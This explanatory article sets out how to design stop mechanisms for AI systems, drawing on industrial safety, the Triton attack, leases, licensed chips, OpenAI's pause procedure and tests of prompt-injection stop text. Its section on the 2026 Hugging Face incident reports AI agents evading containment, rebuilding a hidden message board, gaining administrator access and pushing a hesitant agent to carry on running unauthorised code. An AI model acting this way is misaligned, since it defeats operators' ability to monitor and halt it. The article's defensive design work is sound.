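| Level | How much it reduces the risk | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
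| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

If a fatal accident would otherwise happen about once in 10 years, a level 1 system that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years. A data sheet from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs applies these failure rates to systems that are needed no more than once a year. For systems that work continuously, engineers measure failures per hour instead, according to the British safety regulator HSE.

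An AI operator could set the same kind of target. Suppose the systems in the earlier example have a 10% chance of needing a stop in any year. The quick design's 0.2% chance of a missed stop then means it fails on 2% of demands, which is within level 1. The checked design fails on 10% of demands, which is just too often for level 1. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the technical details to later rules, which could include a maximum failure rate.

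Plants also have to avoid false stops, which are expensive and can be dangerous. Many use three sensors and shut down when any two detect a problem, for much the same reason that requiring two of three approvers works better than relying on one.

One reason to keep safety systems separate from ordinary controls is to reduce shared failures, according to the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group. Older safety systems were typically isolated from other networks. Integrating safety with ordinary control is increasingly common, though few systems combine the two completely. HSE recommends physical separation and different kinds of technology, so that one fault can't disable every protection. This suggests that an AI fleet's stop command should still work when the company's login service or normal update software has failed.

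A study of 34 control-system incidents, which IEC cites, found that 44% originated in the specification and 20% in changes made after the system entered service. In an AI fleet, a specification error might be a server list that omits one of the places where the model runs. The sample is small, but the 20% figure is a good reason to retest the stop command whenever engineers change anything it depends on.

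### Triton: an attack on the emergency stop

In 2017 attackers installed the Triton malware in the safety system of Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refinery and petrochemical company. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reports that they had entered the company's office network by May through a badly configured firewall. They used stolen administrator credentials to reach the industrial network and eventually the safety controllers.

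On 2 June the malware accidentally shut down one controller, which halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the plant after a week. The attackers kept their access for another two months. On the evening of 4 August six controllers began a safety shutdown, and this time investigators found the malware. The refinery was shut down for 10 days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

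The attackers apparently did not want a shutdown. The security firm FireEye pointed out that they could have caused one simply by issuing a halt command, according to TechTarget. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the US indictment of a Russian government researcher alleges that he and others designed Triton to make the safety system unsafe while it appeared to work normally. They could then have damaged the refinery with its emergency stop disabled. No trial has tested these allegations.

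Bugs in the malware exposed the attackers, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). In August the controllers' redundant processors found that their code no longer matched, so the controllers shut the plant down. If the designers had tried to avoid false stops by letting the controllers keep running after a failed check, there would have been no such warning. Part of an AI system's stop channel could follow the same rule and put the machine into its safe state if the program that checks stop commands has changed unexpectedly.

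The June shutdown was an equally good warning, but the engineers found an innocent explanation for it. Treating every unexplained stop as a possible attack means investigating many ordinary faults, but at Petro Rabigh it might have exposed the intruders two months earlier.

The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks and using one-way gateways, which let data out but no commands in. Triconex controllers, the kind Triton attacked, have a physical key switch that controls whether engineers can reprogram them. The FBI advises companies to audit the keys and sound an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode. An AI operator could similarly let employees send a stop remotely but require them to visit a locked room to change how stops work.

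### Commands, leases and gradual restrictions

A stop command works within seconds but can't reach a disconnected machine. A lease (a time-limited permission to run) will eventually stop that machine. A longer lease takes longer to stop it but lets the fleet keep running longer if the renewal server breaks.

Suppose each machine has a 24-hour lease and renews it every hour. If the server fails, every machine has between 23 and 24 hours left, so the operator has about 23 hours to repair the server before the first machines stop. But someone who disconnects a machine just after a renewal can keep it running for up to 24 hours. In general, if machines renew a lease of length *T* every *r*, they can all keep running through a server failure of up to about *T* − *r*, and a disconnected machine runs for at most *T*.

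| Lease | Renewed every | Server failure it survives | Longest run after disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 4 hours | 10 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes | 4 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 30 days | 1 day | 29 days | 30 days |

The 2025 Google Cloud outage, which lasted up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, would have stopped a fleet on ten-minute leases if its renewals had depended on the failed services. A fleet on four-hour leases would have kept running. But an intruder can do a lot of harm in four hours, so the operator also needs a stop command for the machines it can still reach.

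A hosted chatbot can use short leases because its servers have fast connections and restart easily. A hospital needs a longer lease, a warning well before it expires, and some other way of working if it does. Before each trip, a robotaxi should check that its lease will last until it arrives, so that the lease doesn't expire on a motorway.

Having several renewal servers would make accidental stops less likely. But if any one of three servers can renew a lease, an intruder who controls one can keep the whole fleet running after the operator has told the other two to refuse. Requiring renewals from two servers prevents this and still lets the fleet keep running if one server fails. The machines also need a clock that nobody can reset, because turning it back would extend the lease.

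Gradual restrictions let an operator act before being certain that something is wrong. The operator could slow a model down, block its internet access or refuse new users, and stop it completely only if the problem continued. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, stopping is worthwhile when *p* is greater than the cost of a false stop ÷ (cost of a false stop + cost of a missed stop). With the robotaxi costs above, halting the cars where they are makes sense when *p* exceeds about 9%. If they can pull over first, the threshold falls to about 1%. The calculation assumes that the action prevents all the harm, which a partial restriction may not do.

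The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got around a partial repair of this kind. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had been misusing a software package server to reach the internet and leave each other messages. After an outage on 4 July, the security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one route to greater access and rebuilt the server before the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board.

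OpenAI and Petro Rabigh both restarted before they understood what had happened. The leaders of OpenAI's July response didn't know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen signs of the board and the internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had also sent an alert on 27 June.

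It is therefore sensible to let one person stop a system but require two to restart it, one of whom is responsible for finding the cause of the stop. A mistaken stop then lasts longer, but an attacker with a single account can't undo a correct one. The rule suits systems that can be paused without much harm. For the hospital system, doctors might be able to stop their own hospital's copy at once, while the supplier would need two people to stop it in every hospital.

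| Design | How it might cause a false stop | How it might miss a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Someone forges or misuses it | The machine is disconnected |
| Lease | The renewal server fails or someone blocks it | A disconnected machine runs until the lease expires |
| Gradual restriction | A false alarm slows or limits the system | The system causes harm by a route that is still open |
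| One person to stop, two to restart | One stolen account can stop the system | Nobody sends the stop |

An attacker with one stolen account could stop the system repeatedly. To limit this, the operator can suspend an employee's permission to send stop commands after an unexplained stop, as long as other people can still send them.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

Some researchers want to build leases into the chips that run AI models. The 2025 proposal for embedded off-switches would spread thousands of small security circuits across each chip, and each circuit would check for a recent, signed licence. To run the chip without permission, someone would have to defeat many of these circuits.

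In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a variant in which a licence covers a fixed amount of computation instead of a fixed time. A licence that lasts 24 hours at full speed would last 48 hours at half speed. The chip then doesn't need a trustworthy clock, but the issuer can't predict exactly when the chip will stop.

Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, rejects built-in kill switches altogether. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s in which researchers found flaws. He did not object to optional software that lets owners find or wipe a lost phone, because the user controls it.

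The objection is strong where a chip would obey a remote stop command, since anyone who stole the signing key could stop a large share of the world's AI at once. If chips instead need a renewable licence to keep running, the main danger is that a thief with the key could keep chips running that the issuer wanted to stop. To cause a false stop, an attacker would have to block renewals for the whole length of the licence, which would give the owners time to notice.

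But a flaw in the circuits could be impossible to repair, like a verification key permanently written into a chip, and the issuer could refuse to renew a licence. Customers outside the United States might reasonably worry about a US issuer. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and the company denied there were any. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing any feature that would deter these customers. Requiring renewals from two issuers in different countries wouldn't reassure them, because either issuer could stop the chips by refusing. Letting either issuer renew alone would reassure them, but then the chips would stop only if both refused.

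These chips are also a long way from general use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates hardware-enabled controls at low technological readiness, its category for ideas that lack working prototypes. It rates data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips, as highly ready. A company that owns its data centres can therefore build a stop for its own fleet without waiting for new chips.

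When a licence expires on chips in a hospital or power station, restricting them gradually might be safer than halting them suddenly. A chip with an expired licence could continue at a tenth of its normal speed, which would be enough for some essential work but would seriously hinder training a large model. The fallback speed would have to be low enough that someone with thousands of chips couldn't train such a model by running them all at that speed.

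### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a new pause procedure after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a multi-stage monitoring system. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each token, or piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning.

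OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. According to a later OpenAI post, the teams have 30 minutes from being paged to establish that the alarm is false or pause the activity, so almost an hour could pass between detection and pause.

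Under the rule, responders don't have to prove that the model is dangerous, and an argument that lasts longer than 30 minutes should end in a pause. That makes sense for training runs and internal tests, because a false stop mostly wastes time and computing. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have given a day's warning in July, so an hour would probably have been fast enough. An hour could be too slow for an agent that has already found stolen credentials and can use them.

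The published procedure also relies on people to carry out the pause and has no stated fallback if nobody answers the page. A safer version would pause the activity automatically after 30 minutes unless a responder cancels the alarm, so an unanswered page would work like an expired lease. OpenAI describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its eventual goal. In September it told lawmakers that it was building such a capability, according to a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*.

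The system being stopped must not be able to change the channel that stops it. This matters in practice because on 19 July the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### A stop signal that anyone can send

When an AI agent attacks a website, the site's owner usually can't reach the agent's operator or switch the agent off. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether text on a web page could make such an agent stop. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal data and spreading misinformation. They tried four kinds of stop text on agents built from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3, and placed the text on the second page each agent visited.

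The results count only agents that had not already refused the request on their own. The best text, which the researchers developed by automated trial and error, stopped an average of 47.1% of these agents as soon as they read it. A manually written instruction to stop stopped 46.3%, and a notice citing computer-crime laws stopped 22.6%.

Results varied widely between models. The best text stopped 98% of agents in one setup with Grok-4.3. Averaged over all four kinds of text, the rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 but only 8.9% for Gemma4. When the agent's own instructions told it to ignore stop messages, the best text's average fell to 16.4%. The researchers ran each combination once, so small differences between methods mean little. They also ensured that the agent would read the text, which a real website can't guarantee.

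The text also stopped legitimate agents; the researchers write that the signal "stops whatever agent reads it". Without the text, an agent using GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of a set of harmless tasks. This fell to 22% with the best stop text and 0.8% with the handwritten instruction.

Such a signal needs no key or password, so anyone who can put text in front of an agent can use it. A shop could stop agents that compare its prices with a competitor's, and an intruder might stop an agent looking for signs of a break-in. A criminal can tell an agent to ignore the signal, whereas an honest operator may never have considered it, so the signal could stop mostly the wrong agents.

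It will probably also become less effective as developers teach models to resist prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The Hugging Face incident showed why they need to. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code and paused. OpenAI reports that another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and that the first accepted this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and a model that learns this well is likely to ignore an unsigned order to stop too.

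Lee and colleagues regard stop text as a temporary measure and suggest an authenticated channel through which websites can tell agents what they may not do. The software around the model could check the signature and enforce the stop, even if the model would not comply. That would work for agents whose operators cooperate. If a criminal runs the agent, a website would do better to block the agent's account or connection than to rely on the agent to obey.

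### Drills

A fault in a stop channel can stay hidden for years because nobody uses the channel. HSE therefore expects plants to test their safety systems periodically to reveal dangerous faults that nothing else would detect.

If hidden faults develop at a rate of λ a year and a test every *T* years finds and fixes them all, the system is out of order about λ*T*/2 of the time on average. With one fault every ten years and a test once a year, a stop would fail about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4%, which would move the system from level 1 to level 2 on the industrial scale.

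Demonstrating such a low failure rate takes many more tests than most companies could run as full drills. Twenty successful drills in a row, which would take five years at one a quarter, show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Showing that it is below 1% takes around 300 successes in a row. An operator can collect those within a year by automatically stopping one spare server every day. Because a daily test reveals little about faults that appear only when thousands of machines stop at once, the operator also needs to run occasional larger tests.

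Full drills are still valuable because they test the people. The operator can page the staff on duty at night without warning and time how long they take to find the right command, reach the second approver and confirm which machines have stopped. One drill a year could take place with the company's normal login service switched off. Staff should also practise restarting, including deciding whether they know enough to restart.

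Customers need their own drills. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, since the proposed American laws could disrupt work around the world. The hospital could disconnect its scan-reading system for an hour on a quiet morning and see whether doctors can still find the urgent cases. If they can, the next false stop will do less harm, so the supplier can risk sending a real one sooner.
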